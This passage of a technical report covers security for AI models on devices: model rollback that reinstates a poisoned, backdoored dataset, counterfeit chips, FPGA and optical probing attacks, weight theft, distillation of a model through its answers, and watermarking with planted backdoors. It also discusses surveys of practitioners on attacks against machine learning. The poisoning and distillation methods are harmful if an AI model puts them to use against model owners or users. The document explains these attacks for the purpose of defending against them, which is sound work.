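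If the weights are the same but the compiler or the accelerator's software is new, engineers can run the old and new versions on a large set of stored photographs and compare the scores. They can find the photographs on which the versions disagree without knowing which chips were cracked. If there are only a few, someone can examine them by hand.

Response time matters as well as accuracy when comparing versions of a model. Swami (2026), in *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, ran the same image classifier in two ways on the same small Nvidia board while other programs kept the board busy. The answers differed in less than 1% of cases, but 99% of them arrived within 10.9 milliseconds in one version and within 165.1 milliseconds in the other. The slower version ran on the main processor instead of the GPU and used a different numerical precision, so the software alone doesn't account for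 the gap. A line that inspects ten chips a second has 100 milliseconds for each. If one answer in a hundred arrives late, more than 8,600 chips a day will have moved on before the detector classifies them.

Retrained weights need a full evaluation with labelled photographs, and a small test set gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. A detector that misses 6 of 200 cracked chips could have a true miss rate between about 1.4% and 6.4%. If the old and new versions each miss six, the new one could still be considerably worse.

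Using the same test set for every release makes the results look too good. Suppose engineers train ten versions that all have a true miss rate of 3%, test each one on the same 200 cracked chips, and ship the best. That version will typically miss about three, an apparent rate of 1.5%. The factory should set aside some labelled photographs for testing only the version it has already chosen, and replace them from time to time.

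### Rollback of the model, compiler and data

The camera's anti-rollback check compares version numbers. This works for firmware because a programmer who fixes a bug normally builds every later version on the corrected code, but a model with a higher version number can be trained on older data. Suppose version 3 of the training data includes photographs that an insider poisoned to plant a backdoor. The factory removes them to make version 4, retrains the detector and ships it as release 8. A year later, an engineer adapts the detector to a new accelerator, mistakenly using version 3 of the data from the archive, and ships the result as release 9. Every camera accepts release 9, which contains the backdoor again, because 9 is higher than 8.

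An old compiler can bring back a flaw in the same way. The signed manifest should therefore list the versions of the model, the training data and the compiler. The server that signs releases should reject any combination that includes a withdrawn version, and the camera can enforce the same minimum versions in case the server fails to do so.

Old model files can also make new software vulnerable. Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, lets developers include small pieces of their own code in a model. Later versions have a safe mode that guards against malicious code, but Smith and Ingram report that Keras still used the old, vulnerable loading method for files from version 2.12 or earlier, so that old models would keep working. An attacker can therefore bypass safe mode by supplying a file in the old format. A company can prevent this by converting the old models it wants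 to keep and rejecting all files in the old format.

Going back to an earlier version is sometimes right. If release 9 misses more cracks than release 8, the factory will want release 8 back by the next shift. This probably happens more often with models than with firmware, because some model errors only show up in use. Device makers can allow for this by giving each release a security number, separate from its release number, that goes up only when they withdraw something dangerous. If releases 8 and 9 both have security number 4, the camera can switch between them freely. Once the maker raises the minimum to 5, the camera will accept neither.

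These checks apply when the device installs or loads a model, but an attacker with physical access to a server can also roll back data while the server is running. Like Battering RAM, the DDRop attack replays old encrypted data in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). The attacker needs control of the server and a device connected to its DDR5 memory.

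The camera's minimum version numbers are only as secure as the startup code that enforces them. The New Indian Express reported in 2026 that researchers at Kaspersky had found a flaw in the read-only startup code of several Qualcomm chipsets, which in some cases could give an attacker full control of the device. An update can't rewrite read-only code, so no version check on a device with this flaw is fully reliable.

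### Retiring a model

When a customer sells or scraps a camera, the maker wants the weights to be unrecoverable. Reliably erasing 10 megabytes of flash memory is difficult because these chips often keep old copies of data where software can't reach them. If the weights were always encrypted, destroying the camera's key in the root of trust or secure element is enough. This only works if someone resets the camera, and it doesn't affect copies that a thief has already made.

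A retired model can also still affect other models. Engineers may have adapted the crack detector to find scratches, or used its outputs to label photographs for a newer network. If the factory withdraws the detector because of a backdoor, it has to check those models too, and without a bill of materials it may not know that they exist. Customers who supplied photographs of unreleased chips may want the photographs deleted, and the factory then also has to retrain the network.

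The factory should still keep one encrypted copy of the detector, along with its compiler and test results. If a chip fails in a customer's product three years later, engineers can rerun the old detector on the stored photograph to check whether it missed a crack.

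## Field records: counterfeit chips and copied models

Chips in a scrapped camera may still work, and a recycler can take them off the board with heat, clean them and sell them as new. Chip buyers have dealt with this kind of fraud for decades, so the evidence includes police cases and trade reports as well as laboratory work. AI developers now complain about copies of their models too, although a copied model can be much harder to recognise than a fake chip.

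### Four kinds of counterfeit chip

A recycled chip is a used chip sold as new. PC Gamer's *Million dollar GPU counterfeiting ring busted by Chinese police* reports that police arrested 22 people suspected of buying old graphics cards from cryptocurrency miners, cleaning them and repackaging them. A remarked chip carries the name of a better or more expensive part. Tom's Hardware reports that a ring in Shenzhen polished the markings off discarded chips and relabelled them as products of Infineon, Texas Instruments and others.

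An overproduced chip comes from the authorized factory, which made more than the brand owner ordered and sold the surplus itself. A cloned chip is made by someone else from a copy of the design.

Buyers usually start with inspection. They look for sanding scratches under a microscope, wipe the markings with solvent, X-ray the wiring and dissolve the package of a sample to read the markings on the silicon. An electrical test then shows whether the chip works. Some chips also have features that make fakes easier to expose:

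| Type | Inspection | Electrical test | Wear sensor | Unclonable function or device certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled | often | sometimes | yes | no, unless records show an earlier sale |
| Remarked | often | yes, if the test reaches the claimed speed | only if the chip is used | yes, if the record includes the grade |
| Overproduced | rarely | rarely | no | yes, if the brand's owner controls registration |
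| Cloned | sometimes | sometimes | no | yes |

Transistors slow down slightly with use. A wear sensor, or odometer, detects this by comparing two loops of circuitry of the same design, which switch back and forth as fast as their transistors allow. One loop runs whenever the chip has power, and the other runs only during a measurement. If both ran at 500 megahertz when new and the first now runs at 490, the 2% gap suggests long use. Two new loops never match exactly, so the sensor may miss very light use. Older chips that lack the sensor can't be checked this way.

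A physically unclonable function (PUF) identifies a chip by random variations in its manufacture. When a static memory cell receives power, it settles at 0 or 1, usually depending on tiny differences between its transistors. Suppose the brand's owner records the starting values of 1,000 cells in every new chip. If 5% of the values change from one start to the next, the same chip will later differ from its record in about 50 cells. A different chip will differ in about 500, because each cell is about equally likely to start at 0 or 1. A limit of 250 differences separates the two cases almost perfectly, and a cloner can't reproduce the variations that determine a genuine chip's values.

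Other PUFs produce a different output for each of an enormous number of inputs. Researchers showed in 2010 that machine learning could predict the outputs of several such designs after training on enough examples, so a clone containing a trained model could imitate them.

A device certificate does a similar job with cryptography. The chip holds a private key, and its maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a buyer asks whether some H100 data-centre accelerators with unexpected warranty stickers are counterfeit or refurbished. The reply recommends the attestation built into Nvidia's confidential computing mode. This requires a compatible Intel or AMD processor and several layers of software, which is a lot of work to check a delivery. It could identify a counterfeit but would not show that a card was refurbished, because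 a refurbished H100 still has its genuine key.

### What the counts show

ERAI, a company that collects reports of counterfeit and faulty electronic parts, publishes the best-known annual count. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* lists 748 reported parts for 2025, down 29.1% from 2024. The 2024 total of 1,055 was the highest since 2015, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*, but it included 248 parts that the US government reported together. Excluding those parts, the decline in 2025 was 7.4%. About 69% of the parts reported in 2025 were suspected counterfeits, and the rest failed to meet their specifications.

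These figures show what people noticed and chose to report, so they miss fakes sold to buyers who never test their chips. Independent distributors sent in 48% of the parts, test laboratories 32%, and the companies that make components 4%. The count also doesn't measure how many fake chips are in use, since a report may concern one chip or a whole shipment.

The report is more useful on how well the checks work. Of the suspected counterfeits, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, so two-thirds of those with a recorded result had passed. Akhoundov thinks the true share is higher because people often leave successful tests out of their reports. A list of known fakes is also of limited use, because 81% of the parts had never appeared in ERAI's records. Avoiding discontinued chips does not keep buyers safe either, since 36% of the reported parts were still in production.

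Global chip sales grew by 25.57% in 2025, while reports of counterfeits fell. Akhoundov suggests that this is partly because AI components, which accounted for about 35% of the growth, are harder to counterfeit. But sales would have grown by about 17% even without them, so this can't be the whole explanation. Sales are also measured in dollars, so some of the growth may reflect higher prices rather than more chips.

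### Fake graphics cards and dummy servers

Engadget's *Here's what to look for so you don't get scammed* (2026) attributes soaring GPU prices and a "deluge of scams" to AI demand. This doesn't necessarily contradict ERAI's figures, because someone who buys a fake graphics card online is unlikely to report it to a trade database.

Most of the documented fakes are copies of the RTX 4090, a gaming card that can also run AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* explains that the card is easy to fake because its processor has the same pin layout as an older one. A counterfeiter can polish the old chip, print the new name on it and attach it to a suitable board. The only visible difference on the fake in that report was the position of one small resistor. The workmanship has improved since. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090* (2026)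 describes a card with false laser markings on its processor and memory, which an experienced repairer missed at first.

Other counterfeiters leave out the real processor. The card in TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* had a piece of plastic in place of the processor, with a marking that implied a 2030 manufacturing date. In Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project*, the counterfeiter had soldered a dummy processor to the board.

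These cards don't work, and the buyer finds out as soon as someone tries to use one. They are more a threat to the buyer's money than to any model. There is much less evidence of fake data-centre accelerators, and the suspect H100s in the forum thread may have been genuine.

Prosecutors have also alleged that fakes were used to hide the diversion of real servers. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described an indictment over AI servers allegedly sent to China without a licence. The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later government inspection, two men allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas. The defendants are presumed innocent.

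An inspector can't detect a replica server by reading its stickers, but a replica with no working chip can't sign a fresh challenge. The inspector would have to connect directly to each machine, because over a network the real servers could answer from China.

False labels can also disguise genuine chips. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) alleges that workers replaced the labels on genuine Nvidia GPUs with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that doesn't exist, so that the GPUs could leave the country as generic computer parts.

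The supply of used chips for recycled fakes is probably growing. Notebookcheck reports that many H100 and A100 accelerators in China have run at full load for years, that failures are increasing, and that typical lifespans are two to five years. Refurbishers keep them running, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found repair shops salvaging chips from dead boards. This work is legitimate unless somebody sells a salvaged chip as new, which is counterfeiting.

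### What a worn chip does to a model

A counterfeit chip that works most of the time can do more harm than a fake that is just a piece of plastic. If a relabeled chip runs faster than its transistors allow, an addition may not finish before the next step begins, and the chip passes on a wrong bit. Wear can cause the same fault by slowing the transistors.

A wrong bit often crashes firmware, but in the crack detector it may only shift a few borderline scores, so the detector can miss more cracks without giving an error message.

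Ordinary software can also fail without crashing. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor core that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. The program used the result as a file size, so it treated the file as empty and left it out. Still, anyone who checks that calculation by hand can see at once that 0 is wrong, which isn't true of a single missed crack.

Engineers have measured how genuine but defective chips affect models. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training its Llama 3 language model and attributed six of them to silent data corruption, meaning wrong results that come without an error message. That count includes only the cases Meta detected. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Jeffrey Ma and colleagues trained language models on servers known to make such errors. Most of the errors were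 small, but the models ended up with different weights from those trained on healthy servers, and the training loss sometimes jumped.

Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for recycled or remarked accelerators. It is reasonable to expect them to lose accuracy silently, but so far this is an inference from other faulty chips. The check that exposes HAMLOCK, comparing a new camera's scores with a trusted one's, should also reveal this loss, as long as the new camera runs as hot and as busy during the test as it will on the line.

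### Three ways to copy a program or model

Someone who wants the camera's software for a rival product has to get the firmware file in readable form. The copy is then identical to the original, bit for bit. The same goes for a stolen weights file, at least at first, but a distilled copy is a different kind of object:

| | Copied firmware | Stolen weights | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier needs | the readable file | the readable file, or a way to measure the weights | many of the model's answers |
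| Likeness to the original | identical | identical until someone retrains or compresses it | similar answers, different weights |
| Where it runs | on compatible hardware | on most accelerators, after conversion | wherever its maker chooses |
| Main defence | encryption and access control | the same | limits on queries and on what each answer reveals |
| How the owner recognises it | matching bits | matching or related weights | a statistical comparison |

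Distillation means training one network on another's answers. It is a normal way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model. A rival could do it to the crack detector by buying one camera and showing it chips. If the camera gives a score of 0.91 for a photograph, the rival trains a new network to reduce

L = −0.91·ln q − 0.09·ln(1 − q)

where q is the new network's score for the same photograph. L is smallest when q is also 0.91. The rival doesn't need to know which chips are cracked, because the camera supplies the labels. At one chip a second, 100,000 labelled photographs take about 28 hours.

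Secure boot, encryption and a shielded chip don't prevent this, because the rival uses only answers that the camera gives every customer. The maker can slow the copying by reporting "crack" or "no crack" instead of the score, but it can't hide the answers altogether.

### The precedent of FPGAs

Chip engineers had to protect valuable files on standard chips long before they had to protect model weights. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that loads a configuration file, called a bitstream, each time it starts. The file determines how the chip's logic is connected, so a rival who copies it onto another FPGA of the same type has a working clone of the product. Scott Best of Rambus, which sells chip security, compares AI chips with FPGAs for this reason. FPGAs and similar chips also top ERAI's list of reported parts, and Xilinx, the FPGA maker now owned by AMD, is the brand counterfeiters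 target most.

FPGA makers responded by encrypting the bitstream with a key inside the chip. In 2020, a German team led by Maik Ender disclosed Starbleed, a flaw in the encryption of Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs. The chip acted on parts of an altered file before it had finished checking that the file was genuine. An attacker without the key could use this to make the chip place decrypted words, one at a time, where the attacker could read them. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, the researchers said that only replacing the chip would fix the flaw. A designer who encrypts model weights faces the same risk and has to ensure that the chip checks each block before using it.

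The same family of chips was in the news twice more in 2026. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so someone who opens the package and thins the back of the chip can watch its transistors switch. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker could use this method to recover the configuration in readable form, even when the bitstream is encrypted. The configuration leaks through circuitry that repeatedly reads it back to check for errors, so a feature that protects integrity weakened confidentiality.

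Seven months later, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) described a similar attack on designs that decrypt a file in the FPGA's own logic and then use it to replace part of the circuit. The researcher read the decrypted file as it crossed the internal port. AMD's older *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* covers FPGAs made of several pieces of silicon. Someone who takes the package apart can read the unencrypted configuration from the connections between the pieces. Many large AI accelerators are also made of several pieces of silicon.

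AMD considers both optical attacks outside the threat model for these chips because they require specialised laboratory equipment and access to the bare silicon. It advises customers at higher risk to use tamper-responsive enclosures or encase the electronics in resin. In a panel discussion in Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical Access Control Raises New Security Concerns*, Mohit Arora of the chip company Synaptics said that physical attacks are no longer out of scope, because an attack that used to cost $5,000 may now cost $100 or $200. Optical probing can't be that cheap yet, but a camera that stays in use for ten years has to withstand attacks using the equipment available in its tenth year.

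AMD's Versal TR chips, announced in November 2026, build such protection into the package. A second piece of silicon covers the whole back of the chip and monitors for physical attacks. If someone removes this cover, the chip won't start. The Versal TR chips are versions of AMD's Versal AI Edge chips, so the shield could protect model weights as well as circuits. AMD says tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof, and TechRadar notes that independent laboratories can't test the claims until samples arrive in the second half of 2027.

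The precedent fits a stolen weights file well but is a poor guide to distillation. A rival could also try to work out an FPGA's circuit from its inputs and outputs, but a copy that gives the right result 97% of the time is usually worthless, whereas a crack detector that agrees with the original that often may be good enough to sell.

### Stolen files

Public cases of stolen weights have involved ordinary break-ins and leaks by people who already had access, and haven't required microscopes or antennas. In 2022, intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image models appeared online. In January 2024, a language model called "miqu" appeared on a public website, and users noticed that it answered much like the models of the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed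 version of an older model.

The best-documented criminal case concerns the machines that train models. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the trial of Linwei Ding, who uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems, a network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The announcement doesn't mention any model weights, and the case is closer to cloning a chip than to copying a model. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding founded a company in China and circulated a document there that said of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

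A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stand, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the sentence as 12 months minus one day. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

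Encrypting Google's documents would not have stopped him, because his job gave him access to them. Google failed to meet an old requirement, which is to notice when an employee copies far more than the job needs.

### Complaints about distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account is a weak defence. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, partly through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

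Both companies compete with the ones they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records. DeepSeek responded to an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model. It said it had trained the underlying model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained OpenAI's answers, it said, but it hadn't deliberately added any. This is plausible, since people often post chatbots' answers online. But the response concerns an older model and doesn't address the accounts that Anthropic describes.

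One model may resemble another because its developer collected the other model's answers on purpose or picked them up by accident from the internet.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is a feature that a model already has and that distinguishes it from other models. A watermark is a feature that the owner adds to recognise copies later.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing weights, if the owner can get the suspect model's. Two networks that start training from different random numbers have practically unrelated weights. With 5 million weights, their chance correlation would typically be around 1/√5,000,000, or 0.0004. A stolen copy with a little extra training would still have a correlation close to 1. A careful thief can hide this by reordering the units in each layer, which doesn't affect the answers, so the owner first has to match up the units. Related weights prove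 only a common origin, which could be a public model that both companies adapted without copying each other.

Cruder comparisons are much less convincing. In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of basing a language model on one from Alibaba. The group measured how widely certain weights were spread in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the accusation. The comparison reduces billions of weights to a short list of numbers, and models with similar designs may well produce similar lists. Nobody can interpret the 0.927 figure without knowing how high the correlation is for many pairs of unrelated models.

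An owner who can only query the suspect model needs a different test. In 2018, Yossi Adi and colleagues proposed using a backdoor as a watermark. The camera's maker could train the crack detector to give randomly chosen answers to 100 strange pictures that no customer would show it. If an unrelated network has an even chance of matching each answer, it will match about 50, and the chance of it matching 90 or more is about 10⁻¹⁷.

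That number is weaker evidence if the owner chose the pictures after seeing the suspect model. A dishonest owner could query any network, keep the pictures on which it happens to give the answers the owner wants, and claim it as a copy. The owner should therefore deposit a hash of the pictures and answers with a third party before releasing the model. Distillation can also remove this kind of watermark, because the copier probably never queries the model with the strange pictures. And a customer who scans the network for backdoors may find the maker's watermark and reasonably object to it.

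The owner of a language model can put the watermark in the text the model generates. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the previous token determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the sampler slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but a model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. In 10,000 tokens, a model without that preference should produce about 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If a suspect model produces 5,300, that is six standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tries if the tokens were independent.

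Such a result would be good evidence that the suspect model was trained on the owner's text, but it wouldn't show how the text got into the training data, so DeepSeek's explanation would still be possible. To rule it out, the owner needs records that connect the accused company to the accounts used to ask the questions.

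## Surveys and interviews: what engineers report

Court cases and trade databases record only the thefts and fakes that someone noticed and reported. Engineers may know of others, and they know which precautions their own companies take. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering has interviewed chip-security engineers several times, and researchers have surveyed people who build and run AI models.

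### Whether AI chips are special

"There really is not a unique security concern for AI chips," Jim Montgomery of TXOne told Semiconductor Engineering. He thought their computing power might attract people who want to mine cryptocurrency on someone else's hardware. In the same report, Mike Borza of Synopsys said these chips need familiar protections, such as encrypted memory with integrity checks, but at very high speed.

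Another Semiconductor Engineering report is much more pessimistic, describing algorithms that keep changing and models whose inner workings nobody can see. It quotes the Belfer Center's argument that attacks on AI exploit flaws nobody can currently fix. Frank Huerta of Curtail said there was "another universe of problems out there" that developers have no good way to screen for. Attackers look for cases missing from a team's data, which the team may think is complete.

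Most of these engineers work for companies that sell security products or chip-design tools. The table also includes speakers from Semiconductor Engineering's round table *AI* and its later report *Security Threats Converge On IoT, Industrial ICs, Physical AI*.

| Engineer | Employer | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Montgomery | TXOne (industrial security products) | AI chips raise no unique concern | the chip |
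| Mike Borza | Synopsys (EDA software and circuit designs) | known protections have to run faster | the chip and its memory |
| Scott Best | Rambus (chip security) | weights need the same protection as an FPGA's configuration file | the stored model |
| Nicole Fern | Keysight (test equipment) | nearly all AI threats concern confidentiality, integrity or availability | types of threat |
| John Weil | Synaptics (chips for connected devices) | altered weights could make a smart toaster burn the bread | the model in a device |
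| Jeff Dyck | Siemens (EDA software) | comparing a model's answers with data is "not really a proof" | the trained model |
| Frank Huerta | Curtail (development tools) | developers can't screen for unknown weaknesses | the trained model and its data |

Montgomery and Huerta can both be right, because Montgomery is talking about the chip and Huerta about the model that runs on it. The camera's main chip needs a root of trust and a locked debug port whether it runs a crack detector or a music player, but those protections don't make the detector more accurate. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA made the same distinction, saying that controlling access to an AI system doesn't stop it from misbehaving.

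At the round table, Borza said that AI "massively increases the size of the attack boundary", because so many devices now carry models that people can steal, alter or query until they extract the training data. This is consistent with his view of the chip.

Fern's three categories work only if "integrity" includes giving the right answer. NIST's definition covers only improper modification, so a company that relies on it could overlook the risk that glare can cause a detector to give a wrong answer.

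When Hezi Saar of Synopsys said "I don't see a difference", he was comparing the security needs of cars with those of robots and other AI devices, not AI with ordinary software.

The engineers disagree about whether secrecy protects chips. Geoff Tate of Flex Logix, which sells chip designs, said that the AI chips inside cars are hard to attack because so little about their internal design is public. He expected carmakers to worry first about their better-documented processors. Best said that hiding how something works is no longer a defence, because AI helps attackers work it out. The evidence favours Best, though for a different reason. The attack by Kurian and colleagues on Google's Edge TPU required no knowledge of the chip's internal design.

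Some of the new threats come from attackers who use AI, and these apply to ordinary chips too. Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, who co-founded the security company Caspia, said his students used to need a week or two to plant one vulnerability in a chip design by hand. With language models, his group found a way to plant vulnerabilities in 10,000 designs within hours. Mohit Arora of Synaptics recalled a payment-card standard from around 2010 that required ten hours of resistance to side-channel attacks. If AI makes an attacker ten times faster, the same card that once resisted for 50 hours lasts only five and fails the requirement.

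Serge Leef of Microsoft said that customers tell security salespeople "nothing has ever happened", so the seller has to convince them that they have a problem before offering a solution. That is a reason for caution about the more alarming statements, although Montgomery, who also works for a security company, played the danger down.

### What practitioners have seen

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. At each one they questioned a developer who built models and a person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government, and none made chips.

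Of the 25 organizations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Only five of all 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The interviewers also asked which attack would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose data poisoning and six chose model theft. (The published answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one.) Siva Kumar and colleagues think the fear of poisoning may come from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. No organisation chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a mark on an object in front of a camera, perhaps because none of them operated cars or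 drones. Engineers at a factory that inspects chips by camera might answer differently.

Many security analysts assumed that the popular machine-learning libraries already resisted such attacks, and one respondent expected the cloud provider to handle the protection. The chip engineers sometimes leave the responsibility to software developers. When Montgomery raised the danger of unreviewed open-source code in AI chip firmware, Harrison said that protecting against it was "more of a software question". A weakness goes unfixed if the chip company leaves it to the software developer and the developer leaves it to the supplier.

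Siva Kumar and colleagues asked what organisations feared, not what had happened to them. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues used an anonymous 32-question questionnaire to ask about actual attacks. They recruited 139 practitioners through their own contacts and online communities, without paying them. The largest groups worked in healthcare (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%). The paper does not name chipmaking among the participants' fields.

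Twenty-four of the 139 (17.3%) said that someone had got around one of their AI systems. Their descriptions suggest far fewer attacks on models:

| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Inputs that misled a model | 3 |
| Poisoned training | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Ordinary attacks, such as stealing computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Two of the three cases of misleading inputs were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third involved job seekers gaming a recruitment system. One of the two poisoning reports is vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who had to label training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. This is the clearest case in the survey and the most relevant to the crack detector, which also needs people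 to label its training photographs.

If we leave out the two doubtful vehicle cases, three of the 139 respondents (about 2%) had seen an attack on a model. That percentage doesn't apply to industry as a whole, because the respondents weren't a random sample.

In a questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to name their most pressing AI security problems before mentioning any particular attack. They classified 21 of the answers as attacks on machine learning and 35 as ordinary security problems, such as access control. The largest group, 52 answers, concerned data, but these were often too general to show whether the participant meant poisoning, privacy or poor quality.

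In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues built a database of 32 AI security incidents from published and newly collected reports. Many happened because an organisation hadn't followed ordinary security and privacy practice. This supports Lai and Spring's advice to fix ordinary weaknesses first, although 32 incidents are too few to show how common each type is.

### Surveys closer to the chip industry

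A survey for PSA Certified (2024), which runs a certification scheme for connected devices, comes closest to covering chip companies. According to Flaherty's *Edge AI drives need for security*, the 1,260 respondents included device makers and designers, software vendors and "SIPs", presumably suppliers of chips or chip designs. The published figures don't separate these groups.

Of these respondents, 68% were concerned that AI was advancing faster than the industry could secure its products, 69% were giving security more weight because of AI, and 78% believed they still had to do more to prepare. The survey measured attitudes and didn't count attacks. PSA Certified benefits when device makers decide they need more security, and Arm, its partner in the survey, sells processor designs with security features.

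IT security staff surveyed for CyberEdge Group's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* rated proprietary large language models the hardest to secure of 14 kinds of IT component. Six years earlier, the analyst in the Microsoft interviews had called attacks on models futuristic, so opinion has probably shifted, although the two studies asked different people different questions. The CyberEdge ranking also concerns company IT departments, and it doesn't show how often anyone attacks a camera or a design tool.

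### The "1 in 2" figure

Semiconductor Engineering reports that the odds of compromising a commercial AI are 1 in 2, compared with 1 in 400 million for a common device with commercial encryption. It attributes these odds to "an ongoing study at the University of Virginia" and names no author. It adds that a US government commission confirmed the finding in 2021, but in the passage it quotes, the commission gives no odds and says only that attacks on commercial systems are already happening.

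The figures probably go back to a conference slide by David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia. Evans (2017), in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, compared three fields under the heading "Random guessing attack success probability". A year later, Evans (2018), in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, shortened the heading to "Attack success probability". Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, credits Evans for a version that also shows when researchers in each field consider a defence broken:

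| Field | Evans, 2017 | Carlini's version, 2021 | Broken if an attack succeeds with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| System security | 2⁻³² | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ |

The "1 in 2" matches 2⁻¹. The other number doesn't match anything, since 2⁻³² is about 1 in 4.3 billion. Perhaps someone rounded that to 4 billion and dropped a zero. Even then, 2⁻³² is the figure for system security, while the figure for encryption is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. No document connects the slide to the article, so this origin is an inference. The numbers may have come through a 2023 book by Siva Kumar and Anderson, *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, which the article quotes on other points.

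The chance of guessing a 128-bit cryptographic key in one try is 2⁻¹²⁸. For a 32-bit secret, it is 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4 billion, but an attacker can keep guessing. At 1,000 guesses a second, finding the secret takes about 25 days on average, so a device protected by one could be broken into within a month if nothing limits the number of guesses.

The 1 in 2 roughly matches how often a skilled attacker who knew the weights could fool the best-defended image classifiers of 2018 with small changes to the picture. It can't be the success rate of random guessing, because random changes rarely fool a network. Many other defences did much worse than the best of 2018. Carlini describes a test of 13 defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020, in which attacks reduced the networks' accuracy to roughly zero.

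Even for one network, an attack's chance of success depends on the picture and on how many queries the attacker makes. Evans (2018) showed an attack that could only submit pictures to a network and read the scores. It needed fewer than 10,000 queries for one of the easiest photographs, and it failed on the hardest after 256,000.

The two numbers in the article therefore can't be compared, because one is the chance that a single blind guess succeeds and the other is the success rate of a deliberate attack by someone who already has access. Neither is the chance that someone will compromise a product. Attackers usually steal or bypass an encrypted device's key rather than guess it, as the attacks on confidential computing showed. A network that is easy to fool may be safe in a product that gives nobody the opportunity to fool it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine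 Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that other design choices may remove the danger without the drawbacks of making the model itself robust.

The slide's right-hand column compares how strict each field is. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attack doubles a negligible chance of success, while a defence for a machine-learning model counts as broken only when the attack always works. This is a fair criticism of the research, and it supports the view that models lack the guarantees engineers expect from encryption.

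### What people can know about their own systems

Engineers usually know whether their company signs its models or tests them against attacks, so the reports from 22 organisations that they lacked suitable tools are good evidence about practice in 2020. Engineers' concerns are weaker evidence of what companies need. Grosse and colleagues asked participants about several real attacks and one they had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated the invented attack significantly less relevant than the real ones, but some still reported high concern about it. People who already knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them, so a training course could raise concern in a company even if the danger stayed the same.

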